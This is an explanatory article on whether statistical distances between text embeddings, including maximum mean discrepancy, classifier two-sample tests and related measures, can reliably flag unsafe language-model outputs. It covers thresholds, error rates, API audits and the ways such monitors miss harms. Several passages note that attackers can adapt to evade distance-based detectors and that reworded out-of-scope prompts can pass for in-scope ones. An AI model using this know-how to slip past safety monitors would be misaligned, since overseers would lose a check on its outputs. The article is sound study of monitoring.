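# Can Statistical Distance Between Embedding Distributions Reliably Flag Unsafe Model Outputs?

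## What is measured and what counts as a correct alarm

Organisations that run large language models usually check some of the output before or after it reaches a user. One method compares new outputs with a reference set of approved texts. An encoder model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which gives the text a position in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The operator raises an alarm when the embeddings of new outputs lie too far from those of the reference set.

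The usual alternative is a guard model, a classifier that learns from labelled examples to judge whether a conversation is safe. The labels are expensive. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes traditional safety classifiers as trained on thousands of hand-picked safe and unsafe examples, and changing the policy means retraining the classifier. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of guard models from the Qwen team, reports a training set of over 1.19 million samples. Safety-trained models rarely write unsafe answers, so the team generated them with models that had not yet had that training.

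A distance check needs none of this, only approved text. Kadadekar (2026) is mostly critical in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, but grants that the simplest version is transparent and cheap, and that one-sided labels are attractive when harmful examples are sensitive, incomplete or costly to collect. A distance score also takes only some arithmetic and one pass through an encoder, which can be small. Some newer guard models instead reason in writing about a policy before they give a verdict, and OpenAI reports that this kind of reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute in some launches.

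The most interesting reason to use a distance check is that it might catch harms nobody foresaw. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, argue that a defender who catalogues known attacks is always behind, since an attacker needs only one pattern missing from the catalogue. They propose describing safe text instead and treating any large departure from it as a possible threat. For outputs, this method is only about as reliable as the premise, stated in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026), that unsafe responses generally differ in meaning from safe ones and so tend to occupy separate regions of embedding space.

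### One output, from text to alarm

Suppose a healthcare policy chatbot tells a user to renew a subsidy card at any public clinic and bring proof of income. The encoder first splits this answer into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its layers then compute a vector for each token that also reflects the surrounding tokens (Baidya, 2026, *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*). A pooling step, often a plain average, merges these vectors into one vector of fixed length. For all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small public encoder that Kadadekar tests, that vector has 384 numbers, whether the answer is one line or a page long.

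Encoders also cut off input beyond a maximum length, which is 256 tokens for this encoder in Kadadekar's set-up. If an operator embeds a long answer in one piece, the vector may therefore not reflect the last paragraphs at all, even if they are harmful. Splitting the answer into chunks avoids this, but it produces several scores per answer and requires a rule for combining them.

The standard way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

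cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. The bottom divides out the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the result. The value can range from −1 to 1, though for text embeddings it mostly falls between 0 and 1, according to *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025). Many systems first rescale every embedding to length 1. The squared straight-line distance between two such vectors is exactly 2(1 − cos), so ranking pairs from closest to farthest gives the same order with either measure. For example, with two numbers per embedding instead of 384, the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.96 and a squared distance of 0.08.

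Which texts an encoder places close together depends on its training. Baidya gives the example of a model trained to group paraphrases, which may still place a question far from its correct answer because the two share little wording. General-purpose encoders learn from pairs like these. Harm is not a factor in closeness unless someone builds it into the training.

The operator then compares the new output with the reference set. Ganguly and colleagues assembled about 40,000 texts from three public collections of instructions and conversations (Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant) and excluded harmful examples. The healthcare operator would more likely use answers that its own staff had reviewed. In the simplest scoring rule, which Kadadekar examines, the operator averages the embeddings of the approved texts, rescales the average to length 1 and computes its cosine with the new output's embedding.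 The score is one minus that cosine, so it rises as the output becomes less similar to the approved average. Other rules use the distance to the nearest approved texts, or the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the reference set varies in each direction.

A score becomes an alarm only once there is a threshold. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the step out for detectors that read a model's internal signals, and it is the same for output embeddings. The operator takes a second collection of harmless texts, the calibration set C, scores each one against the reference data R, and chooses a tolerable share of false alarms, α. The threshold is the score that only a share α of the calibration texts exceed:

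τ = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores s(x; R) for x in C

With 1,000 calibration texts and α at 1%, the threshold τ lies just below the ten highest scores. The subsidy-card answer sets off an alarm if its score is above τ. Using a different calibration set changes only the threshold, while using a different reference set changes the scores and usually the threshold too.

After an alarm, the operator can choose to block the answer, send it to a reviewer, or stop the model mid-sentence if the check runs during generation.

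### A changed batch or a strange output

The same embeddings can also be used to evaluate many answers at once, rather than one at a time as described so far. An operator might compare last week's 5,000 outputs with 5,000 approved ones to test whether both could have come from the same source. This is called a two-sample test. Ganguly and colleagues similarly distinguish classical tests, which check whether two distributions match, from their own method, which addresses what they call the harder question of whether each single text is compatible with the reference set.

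A verdict on a batch of outputs cannot replace a verdict on a single output, or vice versa. A batch can differ from the reference because thousands of answers have each become slightly more casual, or because questions about dental care have doubled, even if no single answer looks odd. The alarm is then correct, but there is no particular answer to block. Conversely, one very harmful answer among 5,000 hardly changes an average, so a batch test can miss it. Batch tests are useful for noticing that a model update or a new group of users has changed the traffic, but blocking requires a score for each output.

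The errors are also of different kinds. A false alarm means that the test reported a change in a batch where there was only chance variation, and such errors are naturally counted by batch. If the change is real, the alarm is statistically correct, but someone still has to find out whether the change has anything to do with harm.

For a single output, being far from the known data is different from having come from a different source. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction, mainly for image classifiers. A rare but legitimate item can lie far from the known data, and an item from another source can lie close to it if the features don't capture what makes it different. For example, a network trained to tell cats from dogs can confidently classify an aeroplane as one of the two. Text encoders learn from far more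 varied material, but distances between their embeddings still reflect only the differences that the encoder represents.

### Unusual, out-of-scope and unsafe

Distance measures how unusual an output is relative to a reference set. An unusual output is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning it is unlike the data used to fit the system. An operator generally cares about one of two other properties.

An output is unsafe if a stated policy forbids it because of the harm it could do. OpenAI leaves the policy to the developer and gives the example of a gaming forum that might want to screen posts about cheating, which few other sites would do. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* has a middle level, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose rules apply. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) treats a policy as a given set of forbidden outputs and cautions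 that complying with it does not guarantee overall safety, since the policy may leave out something that safety requires. Flagging the same answer can therefore be a correct alarm at one company and a false alarm at another, even though the answer's embedding and its distance from any given reference set are the same at both.

An out-of-scope output falls outside the subjects an assistant is meant to handle, whether or not it could hurt anyone. For example, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes an assistant built to answer questions about a clinical research platform's configuration. If it offers a diagnosis, it may breach regulations even when the diagnosis is right. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, call staying in scope "operational safety" and distinguish it from "generic safety", which concerns harm to users and others.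 They also abbreviate "out-of-domain" as OOD, an abbreviation that most other work uses for statistical unfamiliarity.

The three properties come apart in practice, and the healthcare chatbot can illustrate how:

- Unusual, in scope and safe: the subsidy-card answer in Swahili, when every approved text is in English. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, built a test set on this pattern by machine-translating harmless conversations into Swahili.
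- Ordinary-looking, in scope and unsafe: an answer about a common painkiller, in the same calm tone as the approved ones, that puts the maximum daily dose at five times the true figure.
- Out-of-scope and harmless: a short Python program. This case comes from Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, who define an off-topic prompt as one irrelevant to the domain or scope that the developer's instructions lay down.

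The painkiller answer is hard to detect because, as Kadadekar points out, a safe and an unsafe response to the same prompt share a topic, so their average positions can nearly coincide. The Python program will probably lie far from the reference set, but it may not, since Lei and colleagues were able to reword out-of-scope questions until they resembled in-scope ones. If the healthcare chatbot produced instructions for building a weapon, the answer would be unusual, out-of-scope and unsafe, so a detector of any one of these properties would flag it.

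Feng and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch. They describe a guard model as addressing "is this safe?" and an OOD detector as addressing "is this something I've seen before?", and they accept that some anomalies are harmless. They propose adding harmless anomalies to the reference data as they turn up. This is sensible for the Swahili example but does not help with the painkiller answer, because that answer was never anomalous.

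Experimental labels can blur the distinction between unusual and unsafe outputs. Ganguly and colleagues' formal set-up groups adversarial prompts, toxic content and off-topic queries into one "harmful" distribution, so an alarm on the Python program would count as correct even though it would be a mistake under a policy about harm. Many experiments also score the user's prompt instead of the model's output. Tehabsim and colleagues, who test detectors on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), audited two sets of harm labels by hand and found that they did not reliably track actionable harm. They therefore count detected attack prompts and make no claim about harmful outputs prevented, since the model might have refused those prompts anyway. When the goal is to flag unsafe outputs, an alarm is correct only if the output itself is unsafe under the stated policy,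 however unusual it is.

### Counting the errors

Suppose reviewers label 1,000 outputs by hand and compare their labels with a detector's alarms. The counts are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 outputs, 100 of them unsafe, and flags 80 of the unsafe outputs and 45 of the safe ones. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of unsafe outputs that are flagged, here 80%. The false positive rate, which *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) calls the false alarm rate, is the share of safe outputs that are flagged, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated within one class, but precision also depends on the base rate, which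 is the share of all outputs that are unsafe (10% here). If both rates stay the same, precision drops as unsafe outputs get rarer.

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of a detector's performance. The detector in the table classifies 935 of 1,000 outputs correctly, but a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 900 correctly. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns that when most records are harmless, correct negatives keep accuracy high while the detector misses much of the risk.

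Researchers often want a measure that does not depend on one threshold. The most common is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes the AUROC more simply as the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. The table gives 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless item, and the AUROC is the fraction of these that the score orders correctly. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

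A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless as an alarm. If every unsafe output scores above exactly 95% of the safe outputs, the AUROC is 0.95. But at a threshold that allows 1% false alarms, the detector catches nothing, because the remaining 5% of safe outputs score higher than every unsafe one. Tehabsim and colleagues make the general point that AUROC averages over all false positive rates, including rates that no operator would accept, and they recommend also reporting recall at a stated low false positive rate.

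To compute FPR@95, the evaluator lowers the threshold until the detector catches 95% of unsafe outputs, then measures the false positive rate. If catching 95 of the 100 unsafe outputs meant flagging 270 of the 900 safe ones, FPR@95 would be 30%. The name now usually refers to a rate of false alarms, but in older work on images it can refer to a rate of misses. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats familiar images as the positive class, so its figure is the share of unfamiliar images accepted when the system accepts 95% of familiar ones.

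### What "reliably" has to mean

An operator who relies on an alarm needs to know its error rates before the traffic arrives, so evaluators cannot choose the threshold on the same data they use to score the detector. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, set their thresholds on training data or use the rule that comes with the detector, and never retune on test data.

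The rates also have to hold on new data. A threshold set for 1% false alarms on curated instructions may not keep that rate with real users, who misspell words, switch languages and paste in spreadsheet data. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore distinguish the nominal false positive rate from the realised one, which they measure on separate sets of prompts from real users. They also report recall for each kind of attack, since average recall can be high even when the detector almost never catches one kind of harm.

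Test sets also need realistic base rates. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for signs of hijacking in an AI agent's record of tool calls. In the test sets that included both normal and abnormal samples, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the total, and no evaluation varied that share. Successful hijacks are likely to be far rarer in ordinary use, so precision measured on such test sets is a poor guide to how many alarms a security team could trust.

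Finally, only one of the eleven evaluations tested attackers who adapt to evade the detector. Omitting this test would be serious for distance methods, because an attacker can guess roughly what approved text looks like from the assistant's everyday answers, without access to the reference set.

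## Testing whether two batches of text differ

The embeddings of the 5,000 approved answers and the 5,000 from last week will differ even if the chatbot has not changed, because two random samples from the same source always differ a little. A two-sample test therefore estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed.

The test starts from the null hypothesis that both batches come from the same distribution. The operator computes a statistic, a number that tends to grow as the batches become less alike, and then a p-value. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability of a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The operator rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a significance level α fixed beforehand, often 5%. Rejecting a true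 null hypothesis is a type I error, the batch version of a false alarm, and failing to reject a false one is a type II error, or a miss. The power of a test is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when a particular difference exists, so it corresponds to recall for single outputs.

To get the p-value, the operator shuffles the labels to see which values the statistic takes when nothing has changed. Under the null hypothesis, the labels "approved" and "last week" carry no information, and any other division of the 10,000 texts into two piles of 5,000 was equally likely. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure, which works with any statistic. The operator pools the texts, randomly splits them into two piles of the original sizes, recomputes the statistic and repeats this many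 times. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles whose statistic is at least as large as the original. This permutation test holds the false alarm rate at α because the texts are interchangeable under the null hypothesis, as *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) explains.

That guarantee assumes the texts are independent. If 300 of last week's answers come from one long conversation, they will resemble each other, but shuffling will spread them across both batches. The test may then raise an alarm because of a single user. Sampling one answer per conversation avoids most of this problem.

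Ten thousand texts have far too many possible divisions to try, so software draws some of them at random. If b out of w shuffles give a statistic at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (w + 1)

The added 1 counts the real labelling, which is one of the possible divisions. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact when the shuffles are all distinct and none repeats the original division. Many packages instead report b/w, which can be zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) argues against this because a test that used every possible division could never give zero, and finds that most published values are too low by about 1/w. With 999 shuffles, the smallest p-value an operator can validly report is 0.001.

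### Maximum mean discrepancy

A common statistic for embeddings is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) set out in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*. They look for a smooth function that takes high values on one batch and low values on the other. The MMD is the largest difference in average value that any function in a chosen family can achieve. For the family they use, nobody has to search for the function, because the squared MMD reduces to averages over pairs:

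MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are independent draws from the reference distribution P, y and y′ are independent draws from the new distribution Q, and E is the average. The kernel k measures the similarity of two embeddings. To estimate MMD², the operator averages the similarity over all pairs of approved answers, adds the same average for last week's answers, and subtracts twice the average similarity of mixed pairs, which have one answer from each batch. If both batches come from the same source, mixed pairs are on average as similar as unmixed ones, and the terms cancel. Leaving out each text's similarity to itself makes the estimate unbiased, so it can be slightly negative.

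The most common kernel is the Gaussian:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

It equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls.

The kernel determines which differences the test can detect. If the kernel is cosine similarity and the embeddings have length 1, MMD² is the squared distance between the two average embeddings. Two batches with the same average then have an MMD of zero, however differently they are spread around it. Gretton and colleagues give the related example of a polynomial kernel of degree two, which cannot separate distributions that share a mean and a variance. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, meaning that its MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. That guarantee concerns full distributions, though, and Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, warn that very general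 kernels can have low power in small samples.

The MMD goes to zero both when σ is close to zero, because each text resembles only itself, and when σ is very large, because all pairs look equally similar. Gretton and colleagues therefore set σ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample, a compromise they call a heuristic. Seldon's *Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, the documentation of a tool for monitoring deployed models, describes nearly the same default, with a Gaussian kernel, a median bandwidth and a permutation test. The permutation test remains valid when the median is computed from the pool, because relabeling the texts doesn't change the pool. The tool can also average over several bandwidths, and *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) combines several kernels into one statistic to raise power.

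The test requires modest computing at this scale. Ten thousand texts form about 50 million pairs, but the software can compute each pair's similarity once and reuse it in every shuffle. For much larger collections, Gretton and colleagues offer a version that uses each text in only one comparison. It needs more texts to reach the same power but takes less computing per text.

### A test on eight points

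Suppose an encoder gives each text a single number. Four approved answers get 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four new answers get 5, 6, 7 and 8. The 28 distances between pairs have a median of 3, so σ is 3. Texts at a distance of 1 then have a similarity of 0.946, and texts at a distance of 7 have 0.066.

The table gives the statistic for the real labels and for two of the possible shuffles. In each row, the two batches happen to have the same average internal similarity. The last column comes from unrounded figures.

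| Division of the eight points | Average similarity within each batch | Average similarity between batches | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, 6, 7, 8 (real labels) | 0.841 | 0.443 | 0.795 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, 6, 7, 8 | 0.752 | 0.510 | 0.483 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 and 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0.560 | 0.654 | −0.189 |

There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight points are labelled "approved". No labelling gives a larger MMD² than the real one. Swapping the two labels, so that 5, 6, 7 and 8 are the approved batch and the other four are the new one, gives the same value because the formula treats the two batches alike. Two of the 70 labellings therefore reach the observed statistic, and the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

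With four texts in each batch, the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 2.9%. The operator can reject the null hypothesis at α = 5%, but at 1% no difference, however extreme, would be enough. With three texts in each batch the minimum is 2/20, or 10%, so a test at 5% could never raise an alarm. With five it is 2/252, or about 0.8%, which is low enough to reject at 1%.

The size of an MMD value means little by itself. In the example, changing the bandwidth to 100 lowers MMD² for the real labels from 0.795 to about 0.0015, but the values for the shuffles drop too, and the p-value is still 2/70. An operator therefore can't reuse an MMD² threshold that was set with a different encoder or bandwidth.

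### Other ways to measure the gap

The energy distance replaces similarities with plain distances. It is twice the average distance between the batches minus the two average distances within them. For the eight points it is 2 × 4 − 1.67 − 1.67, or about 4.67. *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2021) restates the result that the energy distance is zero only when the distributions are equal. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) shows that it is an MMD with a particular kernel, and that every MMD is also an energy distance for some measure of distance. The operator doesn't have to choose a bandwidth, but also can't adjust one to tune the test. Two batches with the same broad layout but different small clusters will differ very little in their average distances.

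The Fréchet distance is common in research on image generators. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, traces the name to a 1957 paper by the mathematician Maurice Fréchet on distances between probability laws. The modern version fits one Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution to each batch and compares the two fits. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) gives the formula:

FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½)

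μ₁ and μ₂ are the batch means, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices, which measure how much each coordinate varies and how pairs of coordinates vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. When each text is represented by one number, the second term is the squared difference between the two standard deviations. The two batches in the eight-point example have means of 2.5 and 6.5 and equal standard deviations, so their Fréchet distance is (6.5 − 2.5)² = 16.

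The Fréchet distance depends only on the means and covariances of the two batches, so it misses any other difference between them. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) illustrates this with two clearly different distributions whose Fréchet distance is zero, and emphasizes that changing the encoder doesn't fix the problem. A smaller example is more worrying for safety. Suppose half the approved answers sit at −1 and half at +1, while three quarters of the new answers sit at 0, one eighth at −2 and one eighth at +2. Both batches have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the Fréchet distance is zero, even though a quarter of the new answers lie farther out than any approved answer. The distance is also hard to estimate, because the covariance matrix for a 384-number embedding has 73,920 distinct entries.

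The Wasserstein distance treats the batches as two piles of earth and measures the least effort needed to turn one into the other. For the eight points, the plan requiring the least effort moves 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and so on, four steps each. Unlike the Fréchet distance, it compares whole distributions. However, Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024) note in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* that estimates from samples are biased and converge exponentially more slowly as the number of dimensions grows. Finding the exact plan also takes time proportional to the cube of the batch size.

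A popular shortcut, the sliced Wasserstein distance, projects both batches onto many random lines and averages the distances measured on each line. Sorting the points on a line is enough to find the optimal transport plan there. Bischoff and colleagues warn that this method works poorly when the batches differ along only a few directions, because most random lines are nearly perpendicular to those directions. In 384 dimensions, a shift of one unit along a single direction typically appears as a shift of about 0.05 on a random line. Changing a few medical facts without changing the topic or tone could plausibly shift the embeddings along only a few directions.

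Nearest-neighbour tests use only the order of distances, not their size. In Schilling's 1986 version, the operator pools the texts, finds each text's nearest neighbours and counts how many come from the same batch as the text. If the sources are identical and the batches are large and equal in size, about half of the neighbours will. A higher share means that the batches occupy different regions.

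Nearest-neighbour tests are weak when the batches cover the same regions in different proportions. Suppose dental questions rise from 50% to 60% of the traffic, and the answers within each topic stay the same. The expected share of same-batch neighbours rises only from 50% to 50.5%, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance variation with 500 texts per batch, although a simple count of topics would easily detect the shift. The tests detect some other changes well. When Gretton and colleagues compared Gaussian samples that differed only in spread, with 250 points per batch and up to 2,500 dimensions, a nearest-neighbour test by Hall and Tajvidi did best, closely followed by MMD. Two related tests, which link all the points into a tree of shortest connections, performed poorly in high dimensions.

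### Training a classifier or a kernel

All the statistics so far use a measure of difference that the operator chose in advance, but the classifier two-sample test that Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe learns the measure from the batches themselves. The operator labels every approved text 0 and every new text 1, shuffles them, and splits them into a training part and a held-out part. A classifier learns from the training part to predict which batch a text came from, and its accuracy on the held-out part is the statistic. If the batches have the same source, no classifier can do better than guessing in the long run, so accuracy should stay near 50%.

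The classifier trained for this test is very different from a guard model because its labels record only where each text came from, not whether it is safe.

Under the null hypothesis, the held-out accuracy is approximately normal with a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/(4n), where n is the number of held-out texts. With 1,000 held-out texts and α = 5%, the operator rejects when accuracy exceeds 52.6%. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give an approximate formula for power:

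power ≈ Φ( (ε√n − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) )

Here ε is the classifier's true advantage over guessing and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A classifier that is right 55% of the time (ε = 0.05) gives a power of about 94% with 1,000 held-out texts, but only about 41% with 200. Texts set aside for testing can't be used for training, so the operator has to balance training a better classifier against running a larger test.

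Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried the method on real documents, comparing batches of papers from different subject categories at the machine-learning conference NIPS. With 138 to 394 held-out papers, their neural-network classifier detected the difference essentially every time in all five pairings. The full MMD test detected it in 88% to 100% of trials, depending on the pairing, and the faster single-comparison version in 24% to 97%. However, these categories differ greatly in subject matter. Bischoff and colleagues show that a classifier test can wrongly return 50% accuracy, the value for identical batches, when it has too few samples or an unsuitable network.

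Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, apply the same idea to MMD. A Gaussian kernel has the same shape everywhere, which works badly if some regions are dense and others sparse, or if clusters stretch in different directions. Their kernel first passes each item through a neural network φ:

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y)

Here κ is a Gaussian kernel on the network's output, q is a Gaussian kernel on the original input, and ε is now a small learned number that keeps the whole kernel characteristic. Training adjusts the network to maximise the estimated MMD² divided by its standard deviation, because this ratio largely determines the test's power in large samples. The permutation test then runs on separate data, because a kernel trained on the test texts would partly fit chance differences and make the p-value too small.

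Learning the kernel can greatly increase the test's power. Liu and colleagues compared real handwritten digits with digits from an image generator. With 200 images per batch, the learned kernel had a power of 56%, against 19% for a Gaussian kernel with a tuned bandwidth. With 400 images per batch, the figures were 99.6% and 36%. They also showed that classifier tests are nearly special cases of MMD in which the kernel uses only the classifier's output.

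Another of their experiments compared CIFAR-10, a standard set of test images, with CIFAR-10.1, a later attempt to collect an equivalent set. The creators of CIFAR-10.1 had used something close to a classifier test and found no significant difference. The test with the learned kernel found one in 74% of runs, compared with 32% for a tuned Gaussian kernel.

This extra sensitivity has a drawback for safety monitoring. Training adjusts the kernel to pick up whatever differences best separate the batches, and a new greeting or more frequent bullet points may separate them better than a handful of dangerous answers would. A more powerful test therefore detects more real changes, but many of them are harmless.

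### Dimensions and sample size

Reddi and colleagues argue that the reputation of kernel and distance tests for coping well with high-dimensional data was partly a misunderstanding. The error in estimating MMD² does not grow with the number of dimensions, but the true value may shrink, making it harder to detect that it is above zero.

Their main example uses two Gaussian distributions with unit variance in every direction, whose means differ by 1 along one coordinate, so extra dimensions add only noise. The squared distance between two points averages 2d if they come from the same batch and 2d + 1 if they come from different batches, where d is the number of dimensions. These averages are 4 and 5 in two dimensions, and 768 and 769 in 384 dimensions, the size of the small encoder's embeddings. With a median bandwidth, MMD² falls roughly in proportion to 1/d, so going from 20 dimensions to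 384 shrinks it nearly twentyfold. Reddi and colleagues found that power fell with dimension at every bandwidth they tried. The median worked best for these Gaussians, but larger bandwidths did better for a heavier-tailed distribution with a matching kernel.

Earlier experiments looked more encouraging because of how they added dimensions. In one, Gretton and colleagues shifted the mean along every coordinate, so each new dimension added evidence. Reddi and colleagues propose instead holding constant the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how distinguishable two distributions are. This seems a fair way to isolate the effect of dimension, but text embeddings may behave differently, because their coordinates are correlated and much of their variation may lie along far fewer than 384 directions. Seldon recommends reducing the number of dimensions before testing. That could increase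 the test's power, but a reduction that keeps only the directions of greatest variation may discard the one in which harmful answers differ.

More data eventually overcomes these problems. The permutation test with a characteristic kernel is consistent, meaning that for any fixed difference, its power approaches 100% as the batches grow. But consistency doesn't guarantee high power at any particular batch size. Liu and colleagues also compared simulated particle collisions with and without Higgs bosons, and the test with the learned kernel had a power of 11% with 1,000 samples per batch, 70% with 5,000 and 100% with 10,000.

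Gretton and colleagues prove that no test can have high power at a fixed sample size against every possible difference. To adapt their construction to a chatbot, suppose a provider stores a million of the chatbot's answers and from then on replies with a random stored answer instead of writing a new one. This changes the source completely, but a sample of 1,000 replies has about a 60% chance of containing no repeats, in which case it looks exactly like 1,000 fresh answers.

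A large p-value is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed. An operator who wants evidence that outputs have stayed the same after a model update needs an equivalence test. Its null hypothesis is that there is a meaningful difference, so rejecting it is evidence that any difference is too small to matter. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops such tests using MMD.

### What a small p-value licenses

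If the operator's test gives p = 0.001, it is reasonable to conclude that the two batches of embeddings came from different distributions. The p-value is not the probability that they came from the same one, and it doesn't measure the size of the change. With 10,000 held-out texts, a classifier that identifies the right batch 51% of the time, barely better than chance, gives a p-value of about 0.02. A weekly test at α = 5% will raise two or three false alarms a year on average when nothing changes.

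The p-value also doesn't identify which outputs are responsible. The function behind the MMD can help, because its value at any text is proportional to the text's average similarity to the approved batch minus its average similarity to the new one. In the eight-point example, this difference is −0.15 at 5 and −0.62 at 8, so a reviewer would start with the answer at 8. A reviewer can also start with a classifier's most confident predictions. Both methods rank texts by how typical they are of the new batch, so a single dangerous answer in an otherwise ordinary week may not rank near the top. Gretton and colleagues give the example of a dish of mushrooms, which is poisonous if any one mushroom in it is, so an average over the dish may be the wrong statistic.

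The p-value also doesn't show how the outputs changed. A significant result might reflect a new topic, longer answers, a different language or a wrong drug dose, so the operator has to check the answers against the policy to learn whether the change is harmful.

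## What batch tests have detected in language models

Most researchers who have applied two-sample tests to language models were checking whether a model had changed. A few checked whether its outputs had become more harmful, which required adding a measure of harm to the test.

### Which model is behind an API?

Many companies use a language model through an API, which lets their software send prompts to a model on another company's computers. They see the answers but can't inspect the model. The provider might save money by quantizing the model, which means storing its weights (the numbers that training produced) at lower precision. It might also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on new data, or add a watermark, a statistical pattern in the wording that identifies the text as machine-written. Gao and colleagues developed Model Equality Testing to check whether an API serves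 the model its provider advertises. An auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then runs a two-sample test on the answers.

The test uses the MMD without embeddings. Its kernel counts the positions where two answers to the same prompt have the same token. It is called a Hamming kernel, after the Hamming distance, which counts mismatches. If each word is one token, "The clinic is open" and "The clinic was open" match in three of four positions. Adding "Today" to the start of the first sentence leaves no matches, although its meaning has barely changed. The kernel responds to wording more than meaning, which suits an auditor who wants to notice any change in the model.

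Gao and colleagues chose the Hamming kernel because it works with few samples. A kernel that counts only identical answers can detect any difference given enough samples, but a small sample of long answers may contain no two that are identical. A kernel that counts every shared string of tokens can also detect any difference, but it needs far more computation. The Hamming kernel can miss a difference however many samples it gets, because its MMD depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are "two tablets daily" and half are "eight tablets weekly". If an update changes these to "two tablets weekly" and "eight tablets daily", each position still has the same mix of words, so the MMD is zero, even though half the answers now recommend a much higher dose.

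In simulations, models continued 25 short Wikipedia extracts in five languages. The test compared 250 continuations from each source, ten per extract and each up to 50 tokens long. At α = 5%, it had a median power of 77.4% across quantized and watermarked versions of five models. It was much weaker against the mildest change, storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32. Replacing one model with another was easier to detect. The test distinguished pairs from a pool of 13 models in every trial, except for pairs within Meta's Llama family, where power was about 75% in the reported examples. After only 42 steps of fine-tuning on computer code, a model's Wikipedia continuations had also changed enough for the test to detect the difference more than half the time.

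In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints run by nine providers. Each endpoint served one of four Llama models. An endpoint failed if its answers differed significantly from those of both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of the model in at least five of ten repeated tests. Eleven endpoints failed. Each audit cost no more than a dollar.

An endpoint can fail an audit without giving worse answers. On programming tasks that software could check, endpoints further apart in MMD tended to differ more in accuracy, but the relationship was loose (R² = 0.39). Some pairs were far apart but about equally inaccurate, because there are many ways to get a program wrong. If distance is only a rough guide to correctness, there is little reason to expect it to measure harm precisely.

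### Subtle changes and false suspicions

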